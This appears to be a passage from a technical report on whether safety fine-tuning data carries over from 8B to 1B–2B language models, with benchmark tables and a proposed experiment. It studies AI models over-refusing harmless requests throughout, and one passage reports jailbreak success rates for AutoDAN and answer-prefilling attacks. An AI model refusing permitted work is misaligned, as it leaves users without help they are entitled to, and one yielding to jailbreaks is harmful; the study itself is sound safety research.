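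SmolTulu's weights are public, so anyone can run the missing tests. Test prompts in the training data shouldn't distort the results much. Alrashed checked the SFT data against many benchmarks and found 0.06% overlap with WildGuardMix and none with WildJailbreak, presumably using only Ai2's test splits of those datasets.

#### Small models may need larger training steps

Alrashed's main finding concerns the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples processed before each parameter update. The ratio of learning rate to batch size roughly measures how strongly each example affects the model. The table compares this ratio during SFT for two versions of SmolTulu and the official Tulu 3 models.

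| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Ratio × 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolTulu 1130 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 11.25 |
| SmolTulu 1207 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 0.097 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 0.039 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 128 | 0.016 |

SmolTulu 1130's ratio of learning rate to batch size is 288 times that of Tulu 3 8B. Even SmolTulu 1207, the more cautious version, has a ratio more than twice that of the 8B model.

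After SFT, the high-ratio version scored higher than the low-ratio version on IFEval (61.0 against 47.8) and on GSM8K, a school mathematics test (49.0 against 42.8). The low-ratio version scored higher on ARC, a set of science questions (55.6 against 51.0). The same pattern held after DPO. Both versions trained on the same examples, so a developer who reused the Tulu 3 data with poorly chosen settings could easily blame the data for a weak result.

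The best ratio of learning rate to batch size depends on the skill and can change with model size. When Alrashed tried many combinations on the 135M SmolLM2 model, ARC scores improved with a higher ratio and IFEval scores with a lower one. At 1.7B, both effects reversed. The evidence at 1.7B is thin, since Alrashed compared only two versions and changed both the learning rate and the batch size between them. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to tune refusals on a 135M model and assume that the same settings will work at 1.7B.

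Neither trend predicts how refusals would change. If refusing a scam request resembles following instructions, SmolTulu 1130 should be better at it. But larger steps could also make a model overgeneralize from the safety examples and refuse the harmless warning message. Testing both versions on harmful and harmless prompts would give a first answer without new training.

#### The only safety scores are for reward models

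Alrashed also trained two reward models, which score answers instead of writing them. They started from the same small base model and learned from the same preference pairs as the DPO stage. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. In its safety section, the better answer is a refusal when the request is harmful and a helpful response when the request only looks harmful.

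| Reward model | Learning rate | Batch size | RewardBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolTulu 1130 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 75.5 |
| SmolTulu 1207 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 64.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Not listed | Not listed | 84.1 |

The better of the two SmolTulu reward models is 8.5 points behind the 8B on safety, but only 4.2 points behind on a general preference test drawn from UltraFeedback. This fits the idea that small models have particular trouble telling when a refusal is appropriate. But the two SmolTulu models are 10.9 points apart on safety despite having the same size and data, so better settings might close much of the gap to the 8B.

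These reward model scores don't measure how often SmolTulu refuses. A reward model picks between two finished answers, while a chat model has to start writing without a refusal to compare against. The reward model could pick the better answer while the chat model still writes the scam message, or the chat model could refuse reliably even though the reward model is mediocre.

### Tulu and SmolTalk data on the same base models

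Djuhera and colleagues trained the SmolLM2 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models separately on the Tulu 3 SFT data and on SmolTalk. Within each model size, they kept the training settings the same and changed only the data. This is very close to the comparison that a developer with safety data for an 8B model would want.

The models were then tested on 14 benchmarks, none of which measures refusals, so the effect of the safety mixture is unknown at both sizes. The results do show roughly how much performance on other tasks a developer loses by choosing the Tulu 3 data.

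| Test | 1.7B, Tulu 3 data | 1.7B, SmolTalk | 8B, Tulu 3 data | 8B, SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 tests | 35.2 | 35.5 | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 60.3 | 56.8 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.4 | 52.5 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| MMLU | 49.7 | 47.9 | 62.9 | 62.9 |

The model trained on the Tulu 3 data scores 0.3 points lower on average than the one trained on SmolTalk at 1.7B, and 1.1 points lower at 8B. If the safety prompts took up capacity that a small model needed for other skills, the gap would probably be larger at 1.7B. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Tulu 3 data also have more mathematics and fewer long conversations than SmolTalk, and these differences could hide a loss of other skills caused by the safety data.

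The results also support part of Alrashed's finding. Djuhera and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the small model, 60 times the rate for the 8B model, and kept the batch size the same. On IFEval and GSM8K, their 1.7B model trained on the Tulu 3 data scores about the same as SmolTulu 1130 after SFT, and well above SmolTulu 1207. A high learning rate therefore seems to help on these tests even with a batch size of 128.

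The right learning rate depends on the base model as well as its size. Walsh and colleagues found that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Llama-based Tulu 3 models. Their 7B model used four times the SFT rate of Tulu 3 8B, which is about the same size. A developer should therefore run a new search for each base model, even when reusing the recipe at the same scale.

#### A warning from the coding scores

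Djuhera and colleagues found that the SmolLM2 models they trained scored only 1.8% on HumanEval, a coding test, with either dataset. They attribute this to the limits of a small model, and measured 0.6% for the base model before training it. But Ben Allal and colleagues report 22.6% for the same base model and 28.1% for the official instruct model.

A problem with the prompt format or with extracting code from the answers is a more likely explanation than lack of capacity. A similar mistake in a refusal test could make a safety mixture look useless at 1.7B. Running the official SmolLM2 instruct model first and checking that it scores close to Ai2's 52.4 would help catch this kind of error.

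#### Mixing datasets can remove or dilute the safety data

Djuhera and colleagues also built a dataset, TuluTalk, from high-quality examples in both sources. It has about 808,000 examples, and the 1.7B model trained on it had the best average score of any they tested, at 35.9. The dataset's effect on safety is unclear.

The filter used to build TuluTalk first kept conversations with clear requests and highly rated answers. A second step added back examples from any task category whose share had fallen too far. The categories include mathematics, coding, editing and role playing, but not safety. If a reward model gave short refusals low ratings, the filter could remove many of them, and the second step would not correct the loss. Before training on TuluTalk, a developer should count how many of the original safety prompts remain and how many of those have refusals as answers.

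Combining SmolTalk with the Tulu 3 data keeps every safety example but reduces their share from about 12% to about 6%. The 1.7B model trained on the combined data averaged 35.7 on the 14 benchmarks, slightly better than with either dataset alone. Its refusal rate would be particularly informative because the models trained on SmolTalk, the combined data and the Tulu 3 data share one small base model and had about 0%, 6% and 12% safety data, respectively. The rest of the mix also changes, so comparing the three wouldn't isolate the effect of the safety data, but it could show whether a 6% share is clearly too low at this size.

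### Newer small models

Hugging Face has since released SmolLM3, and Alibaba has released small Qwen3 models. The SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 scores are a poor guide to the safety of these newer models, because a new round of post-training can greatly change refusals. For example, Ai2's previous 1B model scored about the same as SmolLM2, more than 35 points below OLMo 2 1B.

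## Over-refusal in small models

Llama 3.2 1B has a much higher safety average than Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because it refuses more requests of every kind. The average can't show whether this is the reason, because harmless prompts have so little weight in it. Results for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B are available on some over-refusal tests that use only harmless prompts. A separate experiment in which small and large models were trained on the same refusals is even more relevant to the developer with the 8B safety data.

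### How a model learns to refuse harmless requests

XSTest includes a harmless prompt about how to kill a Python process, and a model that reacts to the word "kill" will refuse it. During SFT, a model can learn to refuse based on any feature of the prompt that predicts a refusal, whether the meaning of the request or a single word.

If 95 of 100 training prompts with the word "kill" ask for help with violence, a model that refuses all 100 would be right on 95 of them, so only the other five train it to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

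Other harmless requests contain a real warning sign, but the rest of the prompt explains it. *OR-Bench* (2024), which introduced a large over-refusal test, gives the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. To answer, a model has to connect the question about shoplifting to the person's reason for asking.

Small models might be expected to over-refuse more because they understand language less well. Spotting the word "shoplifting" is easier than working out that a shop owner wants to prevent theft. Given the same training data, a 1B model might therefore learn to refuse based on the word, while an 8B model learns to use the context.

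The argument has two weak points. An 8B model can also learn a shortcut if the shortcut fits the training data, and some distinctions, such as the one between killing a process and killing a person, may be simple enough for a 1B model to learn.

Comparisons between released models give conflicting results on whether smaller models refuse more. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama 2's refusal rate on opinion-survey questions fell from over 50% at 7B to under 10% at 70B. But in *FalseReject* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while the 8B model refused 8.8%. Meta's training data are private, so either difference could come from the data instead of model size.

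### Llama 3.2 at 1B and 3B

The most detailed results for released small variants come from Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, a platform that runs many safety tests on the same models. They used Llama 3.1 70B to classify each response to a harmless prompt as an answer or a refusal. The first three result columns give the over-refusal rate, and the last gives the share of harmful prompts that drew no harmful answer, as judged by WildGuard.

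| Model | OKTest (350 prompts) | OR-Bench (1,319) | WildGuardTest, harmless (971) | WildGuardTest, harmful (754) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.4% | 43.0% | 13.5% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.6% | 5.8% | 3.9% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 26.3% | 2.8% | 91.3% |

The last column counts confused responses as safe, so it is not a refusal rate. Still, WildGuardTest allows the best comparison between results on harmful and harmless prompts, since both sets come from the same project. The 1B model refused about 131 harmless prompts, compared with 27 for the 8B. It also gave fewer harmful answers, about 46 compared with 66. Choosing the 1B over the 8B would therefore avoid about 20 harmful answers but add about 100 needless refusals.

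This supports the suspicion that the 1B model's high safety average comes partly from refusing more prompts, both harmful and harmless. But the average also reflects some ability to tell the two apart. If the model also refused 13.5% of the harmless prompts in the Tulu 3 tests, it would need to refuse about 87% of the harmful ones to reach its score of 87.2.

#### Single words are not the main problem

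Of these tests, OKTest comes closest to checking for surface cues. GPT-4 wrote its questions around words from a collection of more than 1,000 harmful words, and a manual check confirmed that the questions were harmless. The 1B model refused 19 of the 350 prompts and the 8B refused 11, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The 1B model does much worse on the other two tests, which contain more borderline requests and harmless requests inside stories or role-play. It seems to have learned not to refuse over a dangerous word alone, but it seems to have more trouble when the context is complicated. This weakness is narrower than we would expect from the argument about surface cues.

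OR-Bench also contains prompts that a sensible person might refuse. A language model rewrote toxic requests to make them harmless, and a panel of models voted on the results. One prompt that passed asks how to process large amounts of money without raising suspicion. The 43.0% refusal rate therefore probably overstates how often the 1B model would refuse an ordinary user.

#### Size does not explain the 3B result

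The 3B model refused far fewer OR-Bench prompts than the 8B, so over-refusal doesn't always fall as models grow. Deniz and colleagues conclude that greater size is important for avoiding over-refusal, because Llama 3.2 3B did better than the 1B and Qwen2.5 14B did better than the 7B. But their own average over the four over-refusal tests is better for Llama 3.2 3B (93.8) than for Llama 3.1 8B (90.3), which is evidence against their conclusion.

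XSTest adds little here because Deniz and colleagues report a single score for its 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. The 1B and 3B models both scored 89.3%, which is 48 mistakes, so each can have refused at most 19% of the harmless prompts. The 8B model made 29 mistakes, so it can have refused at most 12%.

Some of the refusals may be unrelated to safety. Deniz and colleagues also count a response as a failure to answer if it says the model lacks the information. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B declined 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts. Small Qwen3 models declined about 2% and were right about as often as Llama. Llama models apparently learned to say when they don't know an answer, so an over-refusal test with many factual questions could overstate their caution about harm.

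#### Results from different papers do not mix

Llama 3.1 8B has very different over-refusal rates in two papers.

| Test | Deniz and colleagues | *FalseReject* |
|---|---|---|
| OKTest | 3.1% | 21.0% |
| OR-Bench | 26.3% | 3.5% |

The OR-Bench results probably differ because the papers used different prompts. The full benchmark has about 80,000 prompts. Deniz and colleagues used 1,319, which matches the size of its hard subset, while *FalseReject* used a random sample of 1,000. The OKTest results may differ because of the judging method, since *FalseReject* followed the one from the original XSTest paper.

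Papers can disagree about which of two models refuses more. Deniz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused more of OKTest than Llama 3.1 8B (16.6% against 3.1%), but *FalseReject* reports that it refused less (12.7% against 21.0%). Comparing a 1B result from one paper with an 8B result from another could therefore suggest a size effect that doesn't exist.

### The same refusals at several sizes

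*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using a controlled experiment to test whether stock refusal sentences cause over-refusal. A typical refusal in safety data opens with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", which is almost the same for every harmful request, and then gives reasons that depend on what the user asked.

Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the refusals to 256 harmful prompts from an existing safety dataset, producing three versions of each. The first kept only the stock refusal sentence, the second kept that sentence and the reasons, and the third kept only the reasons. For a request to blow up a house, the third version might explain that this is illegal and could kill people, without saying "I can't help".

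Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on each version mixed with the same 1,024 general examples. Safety data made up 20% of each mix. Because the models were base models, no developer's earlier refusal training could affect the comparison.

The table gives each model's over-refusal rate on 550 harmless prompts, 250 from XSTest and 300 from OKTest. Llama 3.3 70B was the judge.

| Model | Stock sentence only | Stock sentence and reasons | Reasons only |
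|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58% | 51% | 31% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 46% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 53% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 43% | 51% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Removing the stock sentence from a full refusal lowered over-refusal about as much in small models as in larger ones. The drop was 20 or 21 points in the 2B and 3B models and 19 to 27 points in the larger ones.

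The middle column matters most for comparing model sizes, since full refusals are the usual format. In that column, the 2B and 3B models refused 51% and 52% of the harmless prompts, almost exactly the same as the 9B, 7B and 72B models from the same families. With the stock sentence alone, Gemma 2 2B did 12 points worse than the 9B, and Qwen2.5 3B did 17 points worse than the 72B. But the 3B did about as well as the 7B, and in the Llama family the larger model did worse.

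If anything, the judge should overcount refusals by small models, because it counts a response that seems helpful but avoids the question as a refusal, and small models are more likely to give vague answers by accident. The lack of a clear gap is therefore fairly good evidence that small models, at least down to 2B, don't over-refuse more than larger ones trained on the same safety data.

#### What happened on harmful prompts

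Low over-refusal is useful only if the models still refuse harmful requests. Each of the seven models answered at most 4% of the direct harmful requests in AdvBench with every version of the data.

Removing the stock sentence from full refusals may make small models answer more harmful requests. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 such requests, the share answered rose from 5% to 10% for Gemma 2 2B and from 2% to 7% for Qwen2.5 3B, but by at most one point for the larger Gemma and Qwen models. This could mean that small models depend more on the stock sentence to refuse reliably. However, the share also rose by four points for Llama 3.1 8B and six for Mistral 7B, and the increase for each of the two small models amounts to only five requests.

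Kim and Kim tested jailbreak resistance only on 7B to 9B models. Removing the stock sentence made little difference in those models, but a 2B model could respond differently.

#### Why the rates are so high

These rates are weak evidence of how often a typical small model refuses harmless requests, because every safety example in the experiment was a refusal of a harmful prompt and the harmless test prompts were written to look harmful. The Tulu 3 mixture also includes harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, which should reduce over-refusal.

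The experiment therefore does not show whether a small model learns as much from those lookalikes as a large one does. A 1B model might need many more examples than an 8B model to learn that a shop owner can ask about shoplifting. Kim and Kim also used the same learning rate for every model, which may suit some sizes better than others.

Stock refusals don't always cause this much over-refusal. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained with one fixed refusal text refused only 9.2% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, but also only 76.0% of its 200 harmful ones, as judged by GPT-4o. The starting model, the rest of the data and the judge could all contribute to the difference.

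### Do small models rely more on surface cues?

Small and large models with equal over-refusal rates may still refuse for different reasons. Kim and Kim looked at the causes more directly, but only in 7B to 9B models.

In one experiment, researchers picked five words that often appear in harmful requests: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They gave the model 256 refusals that all stated reasons. About 51 of these, which responded to prompts containing one chosen word, also included the stock sentence. The researchers then asked the model 50 harmless questions for each word.

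When the chosen word was "shoot", Llama 3.1 8B answered 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88%. Its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed. When the chosen word was "steal", Qwen2.5 7B answered 16% of harmless "steal" questions, down from 42%. The models had linked the chosen word to the stock sentence, even though the harmful prompts were the same in every version.

Llama's answer rate on harmless "money" questions fell from 60% to 42% even when the chosen word was "shoot", so the effect can spread to other requests.

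In a second experiment, Kim and Kim measured which words affected the model's choice of first token by replacing one prompt token at a time with a blank and recording how much the model's uncertainty changed. They inspected the results for 79 harmless XSTest prompts by hand. In Llama 3.1 8B with full refusals, the most influential part was a risky word in 61% of cases and a meaningful part of the request in only 9%. With reasons only, it was a meaningful part of the request in 99%.

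Repeating a stock sentence affects over-refusal more than its wording does. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of the reasons, Llama 3.1 8B's over-refusal rate rose from 35% to 55%. Because the phrase appeared only in responses to harmful prompts, the model could learn it as the start of a refusal. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one lowered the rate from 60% to 45%, still above the 35% with no sentence.

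When Kim and Kim cut the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as the stock refusal, Llama 3.1 8B refused 31% of the harmless prompts, compared with 54% for the stock refusal alone, so length doesn't explain the result.

These experiments are convincing evidence that surface cues cause over-refusal at 7B to 9B, but they don't show whether small models rely on such cues more. Repeating the word experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B would test that much better than comparing released models. The controlled results and Llama 3.2 1B's good score on OKTest are both evidence against a large difference so far, but no controlled comparison here includes a model below 2B.

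### OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2

Over-refusal is harder to judge in the other small models because Ai2 reports only a combined safety average for each of OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B. A developer can't tell from that average whether the Tulu 3 mixture made OLMo 2 1B over-refuse.

The average may also miss some over-refusal because its judge, WildGuard, can fail to detect refusals. Kim and Kim had people label 550 responses that one of their Llama 3.1 8B models gave to harmless prompts. The labelers counted 26% of the XSTest responses and 42% of the OKTest responses as refusals, while WildGuard counted 21% and 32%. Many of the missed responses probably seemed to help but avoided the question. If OLMo 2 1B often responds this way, even a separate XSTest score from WildGuard would make it look more helpful than it is.

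The two main sources for this comparison lack over-refusal results for the small instruct models as released. Deniz and colleagues give results for Qwen2.5 at 7B and 14B, but none for the smaller Qwen2.5 models or for SmolLM2 or OLMo 2. Kim and Kim's Qwen2.5 3B model learned to refuse from their data, so its results don't describe the instruct model that Alibaba released.

Guessing a model's refusal rate from an older model in the same family is risky. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 models from 1B to 32B by asking them to answer as people from different social groups. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused less often than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused much more often than the first Gemma models.

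A low XSTest refusal rate for OLMo 2 1B would be only partly reassuring, because a model that answers simple harmless prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, may still refuse harder ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent large models refused at most 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the harder ones in FalseReject. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar gap, with 8.8% on XSTest and 48.1% on FalseReject.

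## How to test whether safety data carries over to a smaller model

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a small and a large base model with and without the Tulu 3 safety mixture and measures refusal and over-refusal separately. The developer with the 8B safety data could run this experiment and compare how much the data changed each model, because Ai2 has released the base models, training data and code for OLMo 2.

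### Models and data

OLMo 2 1B and 7B are the best pair for this test, because Ai2 pretrained both on almost the same amount of text. The developer should train both base models on the same SFT mix, such as the one Ai2 used for the 7B, rather than compare the released instruct models, which Ai2 trained on different mixes.

Each base model needs four versions. The table uses the counts from the Tulu 3 mix, which is almost the same size as the OLMo 2 variant.

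| Version | Safety examples | General examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 0 | 828,000 | 0% |
| Half share | 52,000 | 828,000 | 5.9% |
| Full mix | 111,000 | 828,000 | 11.8% |
| Double share | 256,000 | 828,000 | 23.6% |

The general examples stay the same, so only the safety data changes. The double-share version trains for about 15% more steps than the full mix, but this is true at both model sizes. For the half share, the developer should sample from each of the three safety sets in proportion. For the double share, repeating the existing examples is better than adding new ones, because new examples would change the content of the safety data as well as the amount.

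The half and double shares are worth the extra runs because more safety data doesn't always help. *DataRx* (2026) varied the safety share while fine-tuning 7B and 8B instruct models on school mathematics. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another dataset, the models became less safe as the share grew.

### Training settings

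The learning rate needs a separate search at each size. Walsh and colleagues tried SFT rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the 7B model and chose the middle one. For DPO they chose the highest rate they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. At 1B, the developer could start at 2 × 10⁻⁵, then try repeatedly doubling it and repeatedly halving it until the results get worse in both directions. Alrashed's SmolTulu results suggest that the best rate may be much higher than at 7B.

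The learning-rate search should use the full mix and judge each rate by general skills, refusal and over-refusal on a set of validation prompts. All four versions at that size then use the chosen rate. Training the full and no-safety versions at a neighbouring rate as well is a useful check. If the effect of the safety data changes a lot between the two rates, the result depends on the learning rate as much as on the data.

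The training software also has to average the loss the same way for both models, because the method affects how much short refusals count. Lambert and colleagues found that some software weights examples differently depending on how it splits a batch. The split may differ between model sizes because a GPU can process more examples at once with a 1B model. Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it avoids this problem.

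Each version needs at least three training runs with different random seeds. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8B model on 32 GPUs in six hours, or 192 GPU-hours. Twelve runs at 7B would therefore take roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, and twelve at 1B perhaps a fifth of that. A first attempt could use less compute by training on a tenth of every source, which keeps the shares the same. Djuhera and colleagues tested their data filters on samples of about that size.

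### Transfer as a difference of effects

Let R be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and O the over-refusal rate on harmless ones. The effect of the safety data at one size is the rate with the full mix minus the rate without safety data. The transfer gap is the effect at 1B minus the effect at 7B:

T_R = [R₁(full) − R₁(none)] − [R₇(full) − R₇(none)]

T_O = [O₁(full) − O₁(none)] − [O₇(full) − O₇(none)]

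The safety data carries over well if both gaps, T_R and T_O, are close to zero. A negative T_R means the data adds fewer refusals of harmful prompts at 1B, and a positive T_O means it adds more needless refusals.

In this example with invented numbers, both models end with the same refusal rate.

| | 1B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, no safety data | 65% | 40% |
| Refusal rate, full mix | 90% | 90% |
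| Effect on refusal | +25 points | +50 points |
| Over-refusal rate, no safety data | 4% | 4% |
| Over-refusal rate, full mix | 19% | 9% |
| Effect on over-refusal | +15 points | +5 points |

Here T_R is −25 and T_O is +10. The mixture added half as many refusals of harmful prompts at 1B as at the larger size, and three times as many needless refusals. Testing only the finished models on harmful prompts would wrongly suggest that it works equally well at both sizes. Most of the 1B model's refusals had other sources, such as refusals in the general data or confused answers that the judge mislabelled.

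A difference in points can also exaggerate a problem. The safety data raised the 1B model's score by 25 points and the 7B's by 50, but the 1B had only 35 points left to gain, while the 7B had 60. The data therefore closed 71% of the remaining distance at 1B and 83% at 7B, which is a much smaller difference. Reporting both the point gains and the percentages shows how much of the gap comes from the models' starting scores.

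### Experiments that used parts of this design

In the closest published experiment, *FalseReject* trained five base models on 12,000 general reasoning examples, with and without 1,300 examples from its own safety dataset. The prompts in that dataset look harmful but are harmless, and the answers help with the safe reading of the request while warning about the unsafe one. The table gives the share of harmful AdvBench prompts that each model refused or answered only safely.

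| Base model | Without safety data | With safety data | Change | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 66.9% | 97.7% | +30.8 | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.3% | 99.2% | +56.0 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.2% | 100% | +70.8 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 100% | +67.7 | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1% | 100% | +82.9 | 100% |

The safety data raised the 1B Llama's score by 27 points less than the 8B's, almost entirely because the 1B started with a higher score. The data removed almost every failure at both sizes.

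The small models may start higher because they are bad at giving harmful help. Without the safety data, the 1B model also failed to help with 12.7% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, compared with 1.7% for the 8B model. These failures look more like confusion than caution, and the judge had no label for a confused answer.

A second set of runs in the same paper is more relevant to the Tulu 3 mixture because its 12,000 general examples came from the Tulu 3 SFT data. The researchers treated these runs as having no safety data, but a random sample of that size would include about 1,400 safety examples. The runs therefore compare the effect of a small sample of the Tulu 3 mixture across model sizes.

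| Base model | AdvBench, safe | SORRY-Bench, safe | FalseReject, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | 90.4% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.2% | 94.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 99.8% | 94.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 91.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 94.7% | 57.4% |

The first two columns cover harmful prompts and the last covers harmless ones. The small models handled harmful prompts about as well as the larger models in their families and were somewhat more helpful on harmless ones. The paper also gives OR-Bench scores for these runs, but the 0.5B and 1B models have identical scores, probably because of a copying error.

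This is encouraging for the developer, but without a version that had no safety data, we can't tell how much the 1,400 examples contributed at each size. The researchers also used one learning rate for all five models and report no repeated runs.

Jailbreaks worked well at every model size tested. The stronger variant of AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites a jailbreak prompt until it succeeds, had an attack success rate of 91.0% on Llama 3.2 1B, 86.0% on Gemma 2 2B and 87.0% on Qwen2.5 7B. Writing the first words of the model's answer for it succeeded 40.0%, 49.0% and 33.5% of the time, respectively. The test used 200 prompts, so the gap between Llama's 40.0% and Qwen's 33.5% could be due to chance.

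Other experiments varied model size or the amount of safety data, but not both together. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) trained Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models of several sizes to reflect on safety before answering, and over-refusal fell more in the larger ones. It varied the share of reflection examples only on Llama 2 7B. Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples and found that training on answers that gave only reasons still caused the least over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) varied the number of safety and over-refusal examples separately and kept the base model and training settings constant.

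### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose a model refuses 25 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, or 10%. The standard error of a rate p on n independent prompts is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 1.9 points here. If a second model has the same rate on a separate set of 250 prompts, the difference between them is uncertain by about 5.3 points either way at 95% confidence. XSTest alone therefore can't reliably distinguish an over-refusal rate of 10% from one of 13%.

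The number of prompts needed per model to tell two rates apart is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 10% and 13%, n is about 1,770 if the samples are independent.

A transfer gap is harder to measure because it combines four rates. If each rate is near 10% and is measured on 250 independent prompts, the gap is uncertain by about 7.4 points in either direction. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 3,300 prompts per model.

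#### Using the same prompts for every model

Giving all the models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. Some prompts are more likely to draw a refusal from any model, and comparing answers prompt by prompt removes much of that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this as a way to gain precision without adding prompts. If the refusals of two models have a correlation of 0.5, distinguishing a 10% refusal rate from a 13% rate takes about 890 prompts instead of 1,770.

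Suppose two models answer the same 250 harmless prompts. Both refuse 20 of them, the first alone refuses 5, and the second alone refuses 13, so their over-refusal rates are 10% and 13.2%. If the results are treated as separate samples, the 3.2-point difference has a margin of error of 5.6 points either way. Pairing the results by prompt reduces this to 3.3 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists McNemar's test as the paired test for pass or fail results. The test uses only the 18 prompts where the models differ. If both models were equally cautious, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would happen about 10% of the time, so this is still weak evidence that the second model refuses more.

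The transfer gap is the change at 1B minus the change at 7B, calculated for each prompt and averaged over all prompts. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these per-prompt differences divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompts in jailbreak tests often aren't. If a test disguises the same scam request in ten ways, the ten results tend to be correlated. Miller found that accounting for related questions could make the standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements clustered standard errors, which also account for related questions.

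*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove this noise, because that changes the behaviour being measured. It is better to sample several answers per prompt at the temperature the phone app will use and average their scores.

### Why one training run is not enough

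Testing with more prompts measures one model more precisely, but it can't show whether another training run on the same data would give the same result. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8B model with five seeds, and the average over all skills stayed between 59.8 and 60.1. That is reassuring, but an average of 12 tests can stay stable while over-refusal changes by several points, and a 1B model may vary more between seeds.

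Suppose over-refusal varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs of each version, the transfer gap would be uncertain by about 5 points either way, even with unlimited prompts. The developer must therefore not pool the three runs of one version as if they were three times as many prompts. Training with more seeds takes little compute at 1B, so the developer might run five or more there and three at 7B.

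The developer should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, perhaps 5 points for refusal and 3 for over-refusal. The safety data counts as carrying over only if the whole uncertainty range for each gap falls within its limit. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real one.

Comparing two runs of the same version also checks the noise estimate. If the analysis shows a clear difference between two full-mix runs at 7B, the noise estimate is too low. The no-safety version at 7B should refuse far fewer harmful prompts than the full mix, as Ai2 found at 8B. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the test.

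### Checking the answers

Before trusting any rates, someone should read about 100 answers from each version, without knowing which version produced them, and label each one as a refusal, partial but safe help, full compliance or incoherent. The results should report the share of incoherent answers separately.

Two judges, for example WildGuard and a larger language model, should label the full set. In *FalseReject*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the majority label of human annotators on 92.5% of 500 answers. Some of those answers came from fine-tuned 1B and 2B models, so this check is more relevant than most, but the paper doesn't give the agreement for each model.

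Comparing the effects of safety training, rather than the finished models' scores, protects against some judge errors. Suppose training raises the true over-refusal rate from 4% to 10% at both sizes. The judge detects 90% of refusals, but mistakes 6% of the 1B model's other answers for refusals and only 2% of the 7B's. The finished models would seem to over-refuse 14.4% and 10.8% of the time, a false gap of 3.6 points, while the measured effects would be almost equal, at 5.0 and 5.3 points. This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors before and after safety training, so disagreement between the two judges is still a warning sign.

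The developer should run the tests after each stage of training (SFT, DPO and RLVR), because refusals fell after SFT at every OLMo 2 size. The developer should train both sizes on the same DPO pairs and with the same RLVR algorithm. The no-safety version also needs DPO data without safety prompts, or it may learn to refuse during DPO.

At least one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts should stay unused until all the settings are final. SORRY-Bench and the *FalseReject* test set of about 1,100 prompts would work for OLMo 2. *FalseReject* would be less fair to Llama 3.2 1B, because it includes only prompts that at least one of four models refused, and Llama 3.2 1B was one of the four.

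### Common failures

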